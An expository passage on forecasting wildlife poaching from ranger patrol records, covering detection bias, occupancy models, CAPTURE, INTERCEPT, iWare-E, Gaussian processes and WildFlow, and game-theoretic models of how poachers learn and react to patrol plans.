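Ranger records show where real poachers set snares, over many years and thousands of cells, which no online game can match. But rangers collect them while patrolling, not for research, so researchers have to use what patrols happened to find to infer how poachers choose where to set snares.

### From waypoints to grid cells

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes how rangers' notes become data in Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth National Parks in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Patrols carry GPS trackers and log what they see, such as animals, people, campsites, cut trees, cartridges, snares and carcasses. The entries go into SMART, patrol-record software that more than 800 protected areas were using by 2019. Some finds go unrecorded, for example when a ranger who has just found snares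 hears a poacher in the distance and goes after him before logging them.

Researchers then join successive waypoints to reconstruct each route, because rangers typically record a waypoint only every 30 minutes and can walk across a one-kilometre cell in that time without recording a point in it. From the routes, researchers calculate patrol effort, the number of kilometres patrolled in each cell. Xu and colleagues also wanted to count time, because a slow search probably finds more, but the records do not distinguish time spent searching from breaks such as lunch.

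Each row of the resulting table covers one cell in one three-month period. The row contains a 1 if rangers recorded any sign of poaching there and a 0 if they did not. It also lists the patrol effort in that period and the one before, in case earlier patrols deterred poachers. About 20 fixed features describe the cell, including slope, forest cover, animal density, plant productivity, and the distance to the nearest river, road, village, patrol post and park boundary.

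| | Murchison Falls | Queen Elizabeth | Srepok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 4,613 | 2,522 | 3,750 |
| Rows in six years | 18,254 | 19,864 | 43,269 |
| Rows with poaching signs | 2,602 | 937 | 155 |
| Share with poaching signs | 14.3% | 4.7% | 0.36% |
| Average patrol effort (km per cell) | 1.75 | 2.08 | 3.96 |

Rows with poaching signs, called positives, are rare in all three places and extremely rare in Srepok. A model that predicted no poaching anywhere in Srepok would be right for 99.6% of the rows, so plain accuracy is not a useful measure. Some standard methods do predict no poaching anywhere, including the logistic regression that Kar, Ford and colleagues fitted to data from Queen Elizabeth in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*.

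Many rows are missing from the table. In Murchison Falls, 4,613 cells and 24 quarters would make about 110,700 rows, but the table has only a sixth of them, presumably because patrols did not reach the other cells. Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues (2018), in *Adversary models account for imperfect crime data*, estimate that rangers patrol only about 60% of the protected areas in any one year. A model can still forecast poaching in a cell that no patrol has entered, but only by assuming that poachers treat it like patrolled cells with similar terrain. If rangers avoid a valley because it is hard to reach from their post, and poachers like it for the same reason, the forecast will be too low.

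How much rangers see per kilometre of patrol also varies between parks. Srepok has the highest effort per cell and the fewest finds, but its 72 rangers travel by motorbike and see less of the ground they cover. Many of its rivers are impassable in the wet season, which changes where rangers and poachers can go. Poaching patterns and terrain also differ too much between parks for researchers to fit one model to all the records.

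Modellers also can't make up for the shortage of positive examples by using older records. Xu and colleagues had up to 18 years of records for each park but trained their models on only three, because older records are worse predictors. Since those records were made, a park may have hired more rangers, the price of illegal wildlife products may have risen, or loggers may have opened up a new area. Record-keeping changes too. In Queen Elizabeth, a new way of collecting data made the finds from 2015 look very different from those of earlier years.

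### What a blank record is worth

Missed snares cause a less obvious problem, because they make the records wrong in a way that depends on where rangers walk. Conservation biologists have a simple formula for this, which Kar and colleagues adapted:

- chance of finding a sign in a poached cell = 1 − exp(−β × patrol effort)

The number β measures how efficiently patrols detect poaching. If β is 0.3 and effort is measured in kilometres, each further kilometre of patrol has a 26% chance of turning up a sign that the earlier ones missed.

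Suppose poachers hunt in each of two cells in half of all months. Rangers patrol 5 km a month in one cell, which is close to a patrol post, and 0.5 km a month in the other, which is remote.

| | Cell near the post | Remote cell |
|---|---|---|
| Months with poaching | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of finding it | 78% | 14% |
| Months with a find on record | 39% | 7% |
| Chance of poaching in a month with no find | 18% | 46% |

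An analyst who took the records at face value would conclude that the cell near the post is more than five times as dangerous as the remote one. More years of data at the same patrol effort would only make the analyst more confident in this mistake. A short visit reveals little. In the last row, the chance of poaching in the remote cell is 50% before the patrol and still 46% after the patrol covers half a kilometre and finds nothing.

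A β of 0.3 may even be generous. In the Cambodian experiment by O'Kelly and colleagues, searches of about two kilometres found 20% of the snares, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.11. With that value, rangers would record finds in 21% of months near the post and 3% in the remote cell. (The comparison is loose, because a cell with several snares offers several chances to find one.)

*Rangers and modellers collaborate to build and evaluate spatial models* mapped elephant poaching with and without corrections for where patrols had gone. The corrected maps differed from the uncorrected one and from each other. Correcting for patrol bias clearly matters, but the records alone do not determine which correction is right, so the researchers interviewed rangers and managers to judge which patterns were believable. Closeness to water was the strongest driver of poaching they identified.

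### Separating poaching from detection

Ecologists have the same difficulty when they survey a shy animal, and they deal with it by using occupancy models. An occupancy model treats the true state of a cell (poached or not) as hidden, and gives it one probability and detection another. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Against Poaching*, apply it to single patrol visits. Let r be the probability that poachers were active in a cell in a given month, and let p be the probability that a visit finds signs of them if they were. The value of p can differ from visit to visit, because some patrols walk further. The probability of a month's record is then:

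- if at least one visit found something: r × the product, over all visits, of p for each visit with a find and 1 − p for each visit without one
- if no visit found anything: (1 − r) + r × the product of 1 − p over all visits

If a month's records are blank, either there were no poachers or every patrol missed them, and the formula adds the probabilities of these two explanations. An ordinary classifier would treat the month as one without poaching. Fitting the model means finding the values of r and p, as functions of terrain and effort, that make all the records together most probable.

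Repeat visits are what make it possible to tell the two probabilities apart. Take one cell with r = 0.5 and p = 0.4, and another with r = 0.25 and p = 0.8. With one visit a month, rangers find something in 20% of months in both cells, and no amount of such data will show which cell has more poaching. With two visits a month, the records differ:

| | r = 0.5, p = 0.4 | r = 0.25, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
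| Both visits find something | 8% | 16% |
| One visit finds something | 24% | 8% |
| Neither does | 68% | 76% |

In the first cell the two visits often disagree, which is a sign of poor detection. In the second they usually agree.

Kong and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: the cell is either poached or not for the whole month, visits are independent given that state, and rangers never record poaching where there was none. The third assumption is the safest because a snare is hard to mistake for anything else, although a patrol may find a snare in June that somebody set in March.

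The assumption that searches are independent is more doubtful. Rangers remove the snares they find, which leaves fewer for the next visit. Some snares are probably also harder for any patrol to see. Two independent searches with a 20% success rate would have found about 41 of the 115 dummy snares in Cambodia, but the teams found 35. The difference could be due to chance. But if patrols tend to miss the same snares, a second visit that finds nothing is weaker evidence that there are no snares than the formula assumes, and the model will underestimate poaching.

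### CAPTURE and its two layers

Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *CAPTURE*, brought this separation into security games. They objected to three assumptions that PAWS had made by relying on SUQR: that rangers see every sign of poaching, that poachers' choices in one period do not depend on what they did before, and that the number of poachers is known. Their model, CAPTURE, replaces SUQR with two layers:

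- chance of attack = logistic(weighted sum of last period's attack, current coverage and the cell's features)
- chance of a find if there was an attack = coverage × logistic(weighted sum of the cell's features)

The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−score)), turns any score into a probability. CAPTURE gives each cell its own probability of attack, so nobody has to know how many poachers there are. Patrols can also lower the probability in one cell without raising it elsewhere, whereas SUQR's probabilities add up to 1 across the park, so an attack deterred in one cell must happen in another.

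Rangers do not know for certain whether poachers attacked a cell last period, so Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights by expectation maximisation. This method starts from a guess at the weights and uses it to calculate how likely each blank cell is to have been attacked. It then re-estimates the weights from those probabilities, and repeats the two calculations until the weights stop changing much. Because it can settle on a poor estimate, they ran it from 20 starting guesses, which took almost 24 hours for each training set. They cut the time to under four hours by estimating the two layers separately and starting on a coarser grid.

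CAPTURE was tested on 12 years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park, using AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive cell a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. CAPTURE averaged 0.75 for poaching of commercially valuable animals such as elephant, hippo and buffalo, and 0.74 for other animals. SUQR, which had predicted online players best, scored 0.575 and 0.57, only slightly better than guessing. A version of CAPTURE without memory of past attacks still scored 0.71 for both kinds of poaching, so memory accounted for a small part of its lead over SUQR.

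The estimated weights are much less reassuring because they vary widely between years. For one season and type of poaching, the weight on patrol coverage was −10.69 in 2009, −0.7 in 2011, −1.78 in 2013 and −17.39 in 2014. Ten more percentage points of coverage would cut the odds of an attack by 7% at a weight of −0.7, and by 82% at −17.39. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that patrols affected poachers more in 2014 than in 2013, and call the weights the first real-world evidence that patrols influence poachers. Poachers may have become far more cautious within a year, but the change could also come from the fitting procedure. Coverage appears in both layers of the model, where it raises the chance of a find and lowers the chance of an attack, and a small shift in how much the procedure attributes to each effect could change the weight a lot.

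### INTERCEPT and the return to simple classifiers

Kar and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to use CAPTURE for forecasting. The AUC figures had mostly measured how well the two layers together predicted where rangers would find something, given where they patrolled. To plan next month's patrols, a park needs the attack layer alone, and that layer sometimes predicted an almost 100% chance of attack in around 80% of the cells. Kar and colleagues suspect the learning method was the cause. If rangers find something 5% of the time, a 100% chance of attack with a 5% chance of detection fits the records as well as a 5% chance of attack with certain detection.

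"Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching" describes attempts to repair CAPTURE with a simpler detection formula, a penalty for cells that are hard to reach, and the last period's patrol coverage instead of the current period's, because poachers may not know the current coverage yet. None of these changes worked, so the team turned to decision trees, which they had not expected to do well.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests. It might first separate cells within 2 km of a road from the rest, then split those near a road by animal density, and keep splitting until it labels each group "attacked" or "not attacked". It can represent combinations that a weighted sum cannot, such as a road that matters only where there are animals. Rangers and park managers can also read its rules and object to them, and Kar and colleagues say the authorities would not have agreed to a field test if they couldn't.

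The INTERCEPT system uses five decision trees and predicts an attack when at least three of them do. One is a standard tree. Two have an extra feature that helps them pick out clusters by marking cells next to several cells where an earlier tree predicted attacks (at least two for one tree and three for the other). The last two are penalised less during training for predicting an attack where rangers found nothing (0.6 and 0.9 instead of 1), because rangers miss some attacks. Otherwise, INTERCEPT treats the records as complete. It also ignores time, labelling a cell attackable if rangers found poaching there at any point in the training period, which could be more than ten years long.

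Kar and colleagues compared 41 models, in 193 variants, on Queen Elizabeth data. They trained them on the years from 2003 to 2013 to predict 2014, and then on 2003 to 2014 to predict 2015. To score them, they used a measure that Lee and Liu had designed for data with unreliable negatives:

- L&L score = recall² ÷ share of cells where the model predicts an attack

Recall is the share of known attacks that the model predicted. A model that predicts attacks everywhere has a recall of 1 and a score of 1. To score higher, a model has to find most of the attacks while flagging few cells. The score does not count false alarms, which is sensible when some apparent false alarms are attacks that rangers missed.

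| | INTERCEPT | CAPTURE |
|---|---|---|
| 2014: recall | 45% | 39% |
| 2014: share of cells flagged | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| 2014: L&L score | 5.83 | 3.52 |
| 2015: recall | 41% | 63% |
| 2015: share of cells flagged | 4.9% | 37% |
| 2015: L&L score | 3.46 | 1.08 |

The shares of cells flagged are calculated from the other two figures. In 2015 CAPTURE predicted more of the attacks than INTERCEPT, but only by flagging more than a third of the park. That doesn't help rangers, who can visit only a small part of it.

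The scores cannot be compared between years because the highest possible score depends on the share of cells attacked. A perfect model flags exactly the attacked cells, so it scores 1 divided by that share. This is about 33 for 2014, when 3% of the test cells were positive, and about 14 for 2015, when 7% were. The score also assumes that recorded attacks are typical of all attacks. Rangers find poaching where they patrol, so recall measures how well a model does in places they already visit.

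### How much of INTERCEPT's lead was real

Before scoring the models, Kar and colleagues removed about 10% of the test data as contradictory. A test cell was contradictory if a training cell had the same terrain, animal density and level of patrolling (high or low) but the opposite label. They reasoned that no model could predict such cells correctly and that including them only added noise. But a park manager can't know in advance which cells will depart from past patterns, and those are some of the cells where a forecast would be most useful. Removing them raises the scores and probably favours models that closely reproduce past patterns.

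How Kar and colleagues chose the winning ensemble is a bigger worry. They describe INTERCEPT as an ensemble of the best trees with the best voting rule, and they report a comparison of voting rules on the 2015 test data. Five trees with majority voting scored 3.46, three trees scored 3.34, five trees with a unanimous vote required scored 1.97, and five trees with a single positive vote required scored 2.13. They do not describe a validation set, which is data set aside for choosing between versions before the final test. If they made the choice on the test years, some of INTERCEPT's lead is luck, because the best of many variants on a given year will usually do less well on the next.

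This matters most for 2014. Kar and colleagues report scores between 1.80 and 2.23 for single trees that year, well below CAPTURE's 3.52, so INTERCEPT won only because of the vote. The evidence for trees is better in 2015, when even the standard tree scored 2.01 against CAPTURE's 1.08. But CAPTURE produces probabilities, and Kar and colleagues counted every cell at or above the average probability as a predicted attack. A stricter cut-off would have flagged fewer cells and might have narrowed the gap.

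A later comparison suggests that INTERCEPT, which had won a contest between 41 models, added little to a list of places where rangers had already found poaching. Gholami's (2019) thesis, *Predicting and Planning against Real-world Adversaries*, tested a rule that uses no model and predicts an attack wherever rangers had found one during the training years. On F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of predicted attacks that rangers confirmed), this rule scored 0.40, 0.52 and 0.56 for 2014, 2015 and 2016, while INTERCEPT scored 0.41, 0.49 and 0.51. Small differences between these scores are not meaningful, because the test sets were probably not identical: the share of positives in 2014 was 6% in the thesis and 3% in the earlier paper.

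Gholami's own model scored higher, at 0.59, 0.65 and 0.69. It combined a large collection of decision trees with a Markov random field, a model that links each cell to its neighbours and its own past and allows for missed snares. Most of the improvement came from the trees, which scored 0.58, 0.61 and 0.68 alone. The random field helped only when Gholami limited it to the parts of the park with the most finds per kilometre. Using it with one set of weights in every regularly patrolled cell lowered the 2014 score to 0.20. Gholami concludes that poachers behave differently in different parts of the park, though a shortage of data elsewhere may also have contributed.

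### Filtering out weak negatives

Gholami and colleagues then found a way to allow for missed snares without estimating a detection layer. Their method, iWare-E, starts from the observation that a find is reliable however short the patrol was, whereas a blank after half a kilometre is worth much less than a blank after five. It works in three steps:

- Choose a series of effort thresholds. Gholami and colleagues used 16, from 0 to 7.5 km per quarter.
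- For each threshold, train a classifier on all the finds, but only on those blanks where patrols covered at least that distance.
- To predict what rangers will find at a given level of effort, average the classifiers whose thresholds are no higher than that effort.

With trees as the classifiers, training took about three minutes on an ordinary computer, which matters for remote ranger posts.

The filter can overcorrect. In the detection example, a 2 km threshold removes all the blanks from the remote cell but keeps its finds, so a classifier is trained on data that show poaching there in 100% of months. The true figure is 50%, and the unfiltered records suggest 7%. The third step excludes this classifier from the forecast as long as the remote cell gets only half a kilometre of patrolling, but includes it if a planner wants a forecast for 5 km. Real data are less extreme because effort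 in most cells varies from quarter to quarter, but the forecast will still overestimate the poaching risk at high effort in cells that rangers have only ever visited briefly.

The first version of the paper by Gholami and colleagues reported that iWare-E improved AUC by up to 34%, but the abstract of their later corrected version no longer gives that figure. Tests by Xu and colleagues are a better guide. Adding an improved iWare-E to an ensemble of trees raised the average AUC from 0.60 to 0.70 in Murchison Falls and from 0.63 to 0.72 in Queen Elizabeth. They chose the thresholds so that each classifier received a similar amount of data, and set the weight of each classifier's vote by cross-validation (repeatedly holding back part of the training data to check the result).

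### Forecasts that come with a margin of error

Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance of poaching in two cells, one that rangers have patrolled for years and one that they have hardly ever entered. A planner would want to treat the two forecasts differently, but trees give no reliable way to tell them apart. Xu and colleagues therefore replaced the trees inside iWare-E with Gaussian processes, which assume that similar cells have similar risks. A record from one cell makes the forecasts for similar cells more certain and hardly affects the others. Each forecast comes with a variance, which is large where there are few records from similar cells.

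In a test on Murchison Falls, measuring how much the trees in an ensemble disagreed added almost nothing to the forecast. The trees' variance was high where the predicted risk was high, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two. For the Gaussian process, the correlation was −0.20, and the variance was greatest in the southeast of the park, where there are few large mammals and patrols seldom go.

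In the two Ugandan parks, Gaussian processes ranked cells about as well as trees did, with average AUCs of 0.70 and 0.72. They did better in Srepok, with 0.78 against 0.72, and much better there when Xu and colleagues used only the dry season, with 0.76 against 0.62. However, the dry-season data contain only 76 positives in six years, or about a dozen a year, so the scores could easily change by chance. The variance also doesn't correct for biased records, because it reflects how much data there is about cells of a certain kind, not whether rangers missed most of the snares in them.

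### WildFlow and the present level of accuracy

In 2025 Kong and colleagues returned to an explicit detection model and combined it with flow matching, a technique from generative AI. Their system, WildFlow, trains a neural network to turn a rough map of poaching risk into a realistic one through a series of small changes.

Training has two stages. In the first, one network estimates the risk in each cell from a month's finds, patrol effort and terrain, while another estimates the chance that a visit of a given length detects poaching. Kong and colleagues fit both together using the occupancy formula. Nobody knows the true risk, so the second stage uses the first network's estimates as its target maps. In this stage, a third network learns how to turn a simple linear model's forecast, with some random noise added, into the target map. It passes information between neighbouring cells, so a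 patrol in one cell can affect the forecast for the cells around it. To forecast a new month, WildFlow needs only the terrain, the weather and the previous month's patrols.

WildFlow starts from a linear forecast so that it can be trained on little data. It only has to learn to correct a forecast that is already reasonable, whereas generative models usually start from pure noise and need many examples.

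Kong and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Computing it means ranking the cells by their predicted chance of a find and working down the list, noting at each point the precision (the share of cells so far that had finds) and the recall (the share of all finds that those cells include). A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of cells with finds. All the models used the same simple detection formula, so they differed only in their maps of poaching risk.

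| Average AUPR | Murchison Falls, 2017–2021 | Queen Elizabeth, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| WildFlow | 0.411 | 0.205 |
| Graph neural network | 0.384 | 0.162 |
| Logistic regression | 0.367 | 0.186 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.349 | 0.167 |
| Diffusion model | 0.347 | 0.155 |
| Transformer | 0.343 | 0.164 |
| Gaussian process | 0.342 | 0.161 |

WildFlow outperformed the next-best method by 7% in Murchison Falls and 10% in Queen Elizabeth, and was clearly the best in five of the eight test years. But in 2019 the graph neural network, which also links neighbouring cells, outperformed it in Murchison Falls by 0.526 to 0.409. Logistic regression, the oldest and simplest method tested, came second in one park and third in the other, ahead of most of the neural networks. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the small and noisy data, because complicated models easily fit chance patterns in such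 data. Diffusion models, which researchers have also used for robust patrol planning, did badly for the same reason and were harder to train.

These figures come from known poaching hotspots, not whole parks. Each month, Kong and colleagues started from the 20 cells with the most recorded poaching and added neighbouring cells to form groups of up to 25. The test therefore measures how well WildFlow ranks cells within those hotspots, which were identified from the uncorrected records. It is weak evidence about places where rangers have rarely looked. The lower scores in Queen Elizabeth may not mean worse forecasts, because finds were about three times as common in the Murchison Falls records that Xu and colleagues used.

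In Murchison Falls, WildFlow's average AUPR fell from 0.411 to 0.372 without the linear starting point, and to 0.297 without the detection model. The detection model may raise the score without improving the map of poaching risk, because it receives the distance rangers walked in the test month, and knowing where they walked helps to predict where they found snares. The test can only score predictions of what rangers found, since true poaching is hidden in testing as well as in training. The same limit applies to every score for a poaching model that relies on ordinary patrol records.

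### What a forecast leaves out

Kar and colleagues saw INTERCEPT's success as a reason to doubt the future of complex behavioural models in real parks. Later results mostly support that doubt for forecasting. Ensembles of trees and even logistic regression have been hard to beat, while SUQR did little better than chance on the records from Queen Elizabeth National Park. But a leader-follower game needs more than a forecast, because the defender has to know where poachers would go under a plan she has not tried yet.

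In the two-cell game, the SUQR poacher chooses A 66% of the time when the defender covers it two days in three. A classifier trained on enough records will predict that rate exactly, but the prediction holds only for her current patrol plan, so she can't use it to choose a new one. If she assumed the rate was fixed, she would expect guarding A every day to cut her loss from 1.77 to 0.68. In fact, the poacher would mostly move to the unguarded B, and her expected loss would be 1.76.

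Most of the classifiers include past patrol effort, so they produce some prediction when a planner changes it. But rangers go where they expect poaching, so effort and poaching tend to rise together in the records, even if every patrol scares some poachers away. A classifier fitted to such data may predict that more patrolling brings more poaching. This does no harm as long as patrols continue as before, and it can even improve the forecast, since the rangers' choices reflect what they know. It becomes harmful when a planner uses the model to decide how much to patrol. Decision trees also cannot extrapolate. If nobody has patrolled a type of cell for more than 2 km a month, a tree makes the same prediction for 3 km as for 30.

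A behavioural model can always be used to predict how poachers will respond to patrols, but the prediction may not be good. CAPTURE's weight for how poachers respond to coverage changed by a factor of nearly ten between 2013 and 2014. SUQR assumes that every poacher who avoids one cell attacks another, while CAPTURE assumes that he gives up, and neither assumption comes from the data. A forecast is enough if rangers only want to collect snares already on the ground, since a snare can't move when they change their route. If poachers will have time to notice the plan, planners can learn the response from the records only if patrol coverage has changed for reasons unrelated to poaching.

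## What poachers know about patrols and how they react

A poacher can respond to a patrol plan only if he knows something about it. The standard game assumes that the attacker knows how likely each target is to be covered under the defender's current mixed strategy, but not which roster the defender will draw on a given day. Real poachers may know more or much less than this.

### Informers

Yang and colleagues reported that some villagers in Uganda tell poachers when a patrol leaves and where it is going. This shows that poachers keep track of patrols, but it is not quite evidence for the game's assumption that they know how often rangers patrol each area, because the tips reveal the plan for a particular day, which the game treats as secret.

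In the two-cell game, a poacher who always hears where the patrol is goes to B when it is in A and to A when it is in B. Under the two-thirds plan, the defender then loses 2 on two days out of three and 6 on the third, an average of 3.33 instead of 1.33. She would do better to guard A every day and lose 2 a day. If the poacher gets tips only on some days, guarding A every day is better once he gets them more than one day in three.

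Kuiper, Olivier and colleagues (2025), in *Colluding rhino poachers exploit space–time variation in opportunity and risk*, studied 560 poaching incidents between 2011 and 2021 at Sabi Sand, a private reserve beside Kruger National Park in South Africa. Polygraph tests and follow-up investigations at Sabi Sand and several neighbouring reserves revealed numerous cases of rangers helping poachers, mainly by telling them where rhinos and patrols were. Poachers also killed more rhinos close to the five ranger camps, the opposite of what one would expect if they were simply avoiding rangers.

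Carcasses might cluster near ranger camps because rangers find more of them there, or because the reserve put the camps where poaching was worst. Kuiper and colleagues reply that staff find an estimated 95% to 100% of carcasses within a month, and that the camps stayed in the same places while the hotspots moved. The link between camps and collusion is still indirect, since a map of carcasses can't show who passed on information and a failed polygraph test isn't proof. Rhino horn is valuable enough for poachers to pay for inside information, which somebody snaring antelope for food probably can't afford.

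### Learning the plan by watching

A poacher without an informer has to learn the coverage by watching. If he watched cell A every day for a month under the two-thirds plan, he would see the patrol about 20 times, but the count could easily be 15 or 25 by chance. He could not reliably tell 60% coverage from 70%, and he would have watched only one of the park's thousands of cells. The rangers may also have changed the plan by the end of the month.

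Because poachers put little effort into surveillance, Fang and colleagues expect them to be slow to notice changes in the patrol plan. This delay is a problem for the standard game only if the defender varies her plan, because under a fixed plan coverage stays the same from year to year.

### When the same plan works either way

In the two-cell game, the defender's best plan is the same whether or not poachers are watching, because it is also part of a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues prove when this holds.

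The defender's Nash plans are exactly her minimax plans, which make the attacker's best target worth as little as possible to him. Covering A two thirds of the time gives the poacher an expected payoff of 2/3 in either cell, and any other coverage makes one of the cells worth more. The proof rescales the attacker's probabilities of striking each target so that the game becomes zero-sum. Mathematicians had long known that the two kinds of plan coincide in zero-sum games.

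The second step shows that the best plan to commit to is also a minimax plan, as long as a patrol can skip any target on its route. If it were not, the attacker's favourite targets would be worth more to him than under a minimax plan. The defender could then start from a minimax plan and reduce its coverage of those targets until they were only just more attractive to him than the rest. He would still choose among the same targets, but each would have more coverage than under the original plan. The defender would be better off, so the original plan could not have been the best.

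The defender and attacker also don't need to have the same Nash equilibrium in mind when there are several. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that any equilibrium strategy for the defender is in equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the attacker.

The second step fails if a patrol has to cover everything on its route, as a team on foot more or less does. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a patrol can take a route through either cells 1 and 2 or cells 3 and 4.

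| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cells 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, not caught | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Attacker, caught | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Defender, attack succeeds | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| Defender, attack stopped | 10 | −2 | 1 |

The attacker never wants cells 3 or 4. If he is watching, the defender should still spend half her time there, because any more time on the first route would make him prefer cell 2 to cell 1. She then gets 9.5. If he is not watching, time spent in cells 3 and 4 is wasted because it can't influence him. In the only equilibrium, she takes the first route every day, he attacks cell 2, and she gets −2.

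Korzhyk and colleagues found that such cases were rare in randomly generated games with ten targets each. They generated 1,000 games for each of many settings. When each route covered two or three targets and the attacker struck one, the Stackelberg plan was not a Nash plan in fewer than 6% of the games. With enough routes, it was a Nash plan in every game.

It failed much more often when the attacker struck two or three targets at once, as a poacher does if he sets snares in several cells. In one example, the attacker picks two cells out of three. Cell 1 might hold the last rhinos in the park, and the defender loses 11 if an attack there succeeds and 10 even if she stops it. In each of the other two cells, she loses 3 if an attack succeeds and nothing if she stops it. Patrolling cell 1 hardly reduces the damage from an attack, so it is worth doing only if it keeps the poacher away. If he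 watches the patrols, she covers cell 1 two thirds of the time, he attacks the other two cells, and she loses 5 on average. If he doesn't watch them, the only equilibrium leaves cell 1 unguarded, he always attacks it, and she loses 12.5 on average.

In this game, the defender should probably plan as if the poacher were watching her patrols. If he is, this plan reduces her loss by 7.5 points compared with the other plan. If he isn't and plays his part of the Nash equilibrium, she loses 12.83 points, only a third of a point more than with the other plan.

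The theorem does not show that observation is unimportant in general. A poacher who plays a Nash equilibrium without watching patrols must have worked out what the defender will do, which requires knowing her payoffs as well as his own. Korzhyk and colleagues do not model attackers who choose imperfectly, and neither of their two cases covers a poacher who acts on last month's patrol plan.

### Acting on old information

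Fang and colleagues designed the green security game for poachers whose information is out of date. The game runs for a fixed number of rounds, and the defender sets a new mixed strategy at the start of each. Attackers choose targets by SUQR, except that they respond to a weighted average of recent plans instead of the current one:

- believed coverage = α₀ × this round's coverage + α₁ × last round's coverage + … + α_Γ × the coverage Γ rounds ago

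The weights α add up to 1, and Γ is the attacker's memory length. A poacher with a memory length of 2 might put a weight of 0.2 on this month, 0.5 on last month and 0.3 on the month before. If the coverage of his favourite cell has risen from 20% to 50% to 80% over those three months, he believes it is 47% (0.2 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 20). The standard game is the special case in which α₀ is 1. The model assumes that every attacker has the same memory length and weights, and that the defender knows them.

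Defenders can exploit poachers' outdated information. Fang and colleagues show this with a ranger who protects two equally important areas. She can guard one area a day and catches every snare set there. Last year she chose between the areas at random, and if she continues she will catch 50% of the snares. Suppose that poachers revise their plans every two weeks, based on what they last saw her do. She guards the first area for the first two weeks of January, while the poachers still split their snares evenly, so she catches half. The poachers then move all their snares to the second area, but she moves there at the same time and catches them all. Over the month she catches 75%.

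The trick works only if poachers judge where to set snares from past patrols alone. A poacher who foresees the mid-January switch sets all his snares in the first area just as patrols leave it, and loses none of them for the rest of the month.

| Share of snares caught in January | Random choice every day | Switch after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Poachers react to the previous two weeks | 50% | 75% |
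| Poachers foresee the mid-month switch | 50% | 25% |
| Poachers foresee both moves | 50% | 0% |

Fang and colleagues note that the poachers "must then be expected to adapt further", but their model cannot represent this because its attackers always average past plans and never notice a pattern. Random daily patrols catch half the snares whatever the poachers believe, so switching plans relies on the poachers not noticing the pattern.

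### Planning several rounds ahead

Ideally the defender would plan all rounds together, since each round's plan affects what poachers will believe later. With 100 rounds and ten targets, this means choosing 1,000 coverage levels at once, and a computer can easily get stuck on a poor solution. Fang and colleagues offer two shortcuts.

In each round, PlanAhead-M finds the best plans for that round and the next M − 1, as if the game ended there. It uses only the first plan, then repeats the calculation in the next round. With M = 1, it plans only for the current round.

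Planning two rounds ahead usually works well, but it can make the guard postpone the better action indefinitely. In an example from the paper, the poacher always attacks whichever of two areas the guard did not protect in the last round. Stopping him in area 2 is worth 100 points, say, and failing to stop him there is worth 3. In area 1 the values are 2 and 1. He is about to attack area 2. If the guard stops him now, she earns 100 points, then 2 in the next round. If she lets him succeed now, she earns 3, then 100 for stopping him in the next round, which is one point more in total. So she waits, and in the next round the same calculation leads her to wait again. She averages about 3 points per round, while alternating between the areas would average 51. Fang and colleagues fix this by giving future rounds less weight. If the next round counts for only three quarters as much as the current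 one, waiting is worth 78 points and acting now is worth 101.5.

FixedSequence-M instead finds a sequence of M plans for the defender to repeat until the end of the game. It takes much less computing, and rangers only have to learn a few plans. It also comes with a guarantee. If attackers respond only to the previous round and the game is long, the best repeating sequence earns at least 1 − 1/M of the best possible result, measured in normalised payoffs. That is half for two plans and three quarters for four. (In a game of 100 rounds, the guarantee for four plans is 69%.)

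The fraction comes from taking a good run of M rounds from the ideal schedule and repeating it. Poachers respond as they would in the ideal schedule, except in the first round of each repeat, when the previous plan they remember is different. If they remember Γ rounds, this affects the first Γ rounds of each repeat, and the guarantee falls to 1 − Γ/M.

In the two-cell game, the defender's best unchanging plan loses 1.44 against the SUQR poacher from the earlier examples. Suppose he responds only to last month's plan, and she alternates monthly between guarding A every day and guarding B every day. When she guards A, he remembers her in B and almost always attacks A, where she is patrolling. When she guards B, he remembers her in A and mostly attacks B, although 12% of the time he still attacks A, which is unguarded. Her average loss falls to 0.36.

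But if the poacher knows the current plan, the defender loses 3.87 with the same alternation. When some poachers know the plan and others don't, alternating beats the unchanging plan only if fewer than about three in ten know it. That threshold is low for a place where villagers pass on news of patrols.

Fang and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with 100 attackers, ten targets and four guards. Planning ahead helped considerably when attackers gave the current plan less than half the weight in their beliefs about patrols, but made little difference when they knew the current plan perfectly. Alternating between two plans was almost useless against attackers who averaged the previous two rounds, because those rounds always included one of each plan, so the attackers' belief never changed.

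Fang and colleagues also tested what happens when the defender is wrong about the attackers' memory length. The defender assumed a length of 3. When the true length was 1 or 2, planning ahead still did significantly better than an unchanging plan. When it was 4, attackers could exploit the defender's planning, so the researchers conclude that overestimating memory is safer than underestimating it. Nobody has measured the memory length of real poachers, and the researchers left estimating it for later work.

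### Do poachers react to patrols?

All these plans depend on poachers moving when patrols move. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, looked for such a response in Queen Elizabeth National Park, so that they could test MIRROR, their planning algorithm, on realistic poachers. They calculated patrol effort from 138,000 GPS waypoints, collected over seven years, and fitted this formula:

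- chance of detecting illegal activity = logistic(attractiveness of the cell + γ × current patrol effort + β × past patrol effort)

γ allows for the fact that rangers find more where they patrol more. A negative β means that rangers find less in cells that they patrolled heavily before. β was negative and statistically significant for every combination of periods they tried:

| Past effort measured over | Activity measured over | β | Change in the odds of detection |
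|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | −0.165 | −15% |
| 3 months | 3 months | −0.077 | −7% |
| 1 year | 1 month | −0.217 | −20% |
| 1 year | 3 months | −0.042 | −4% |
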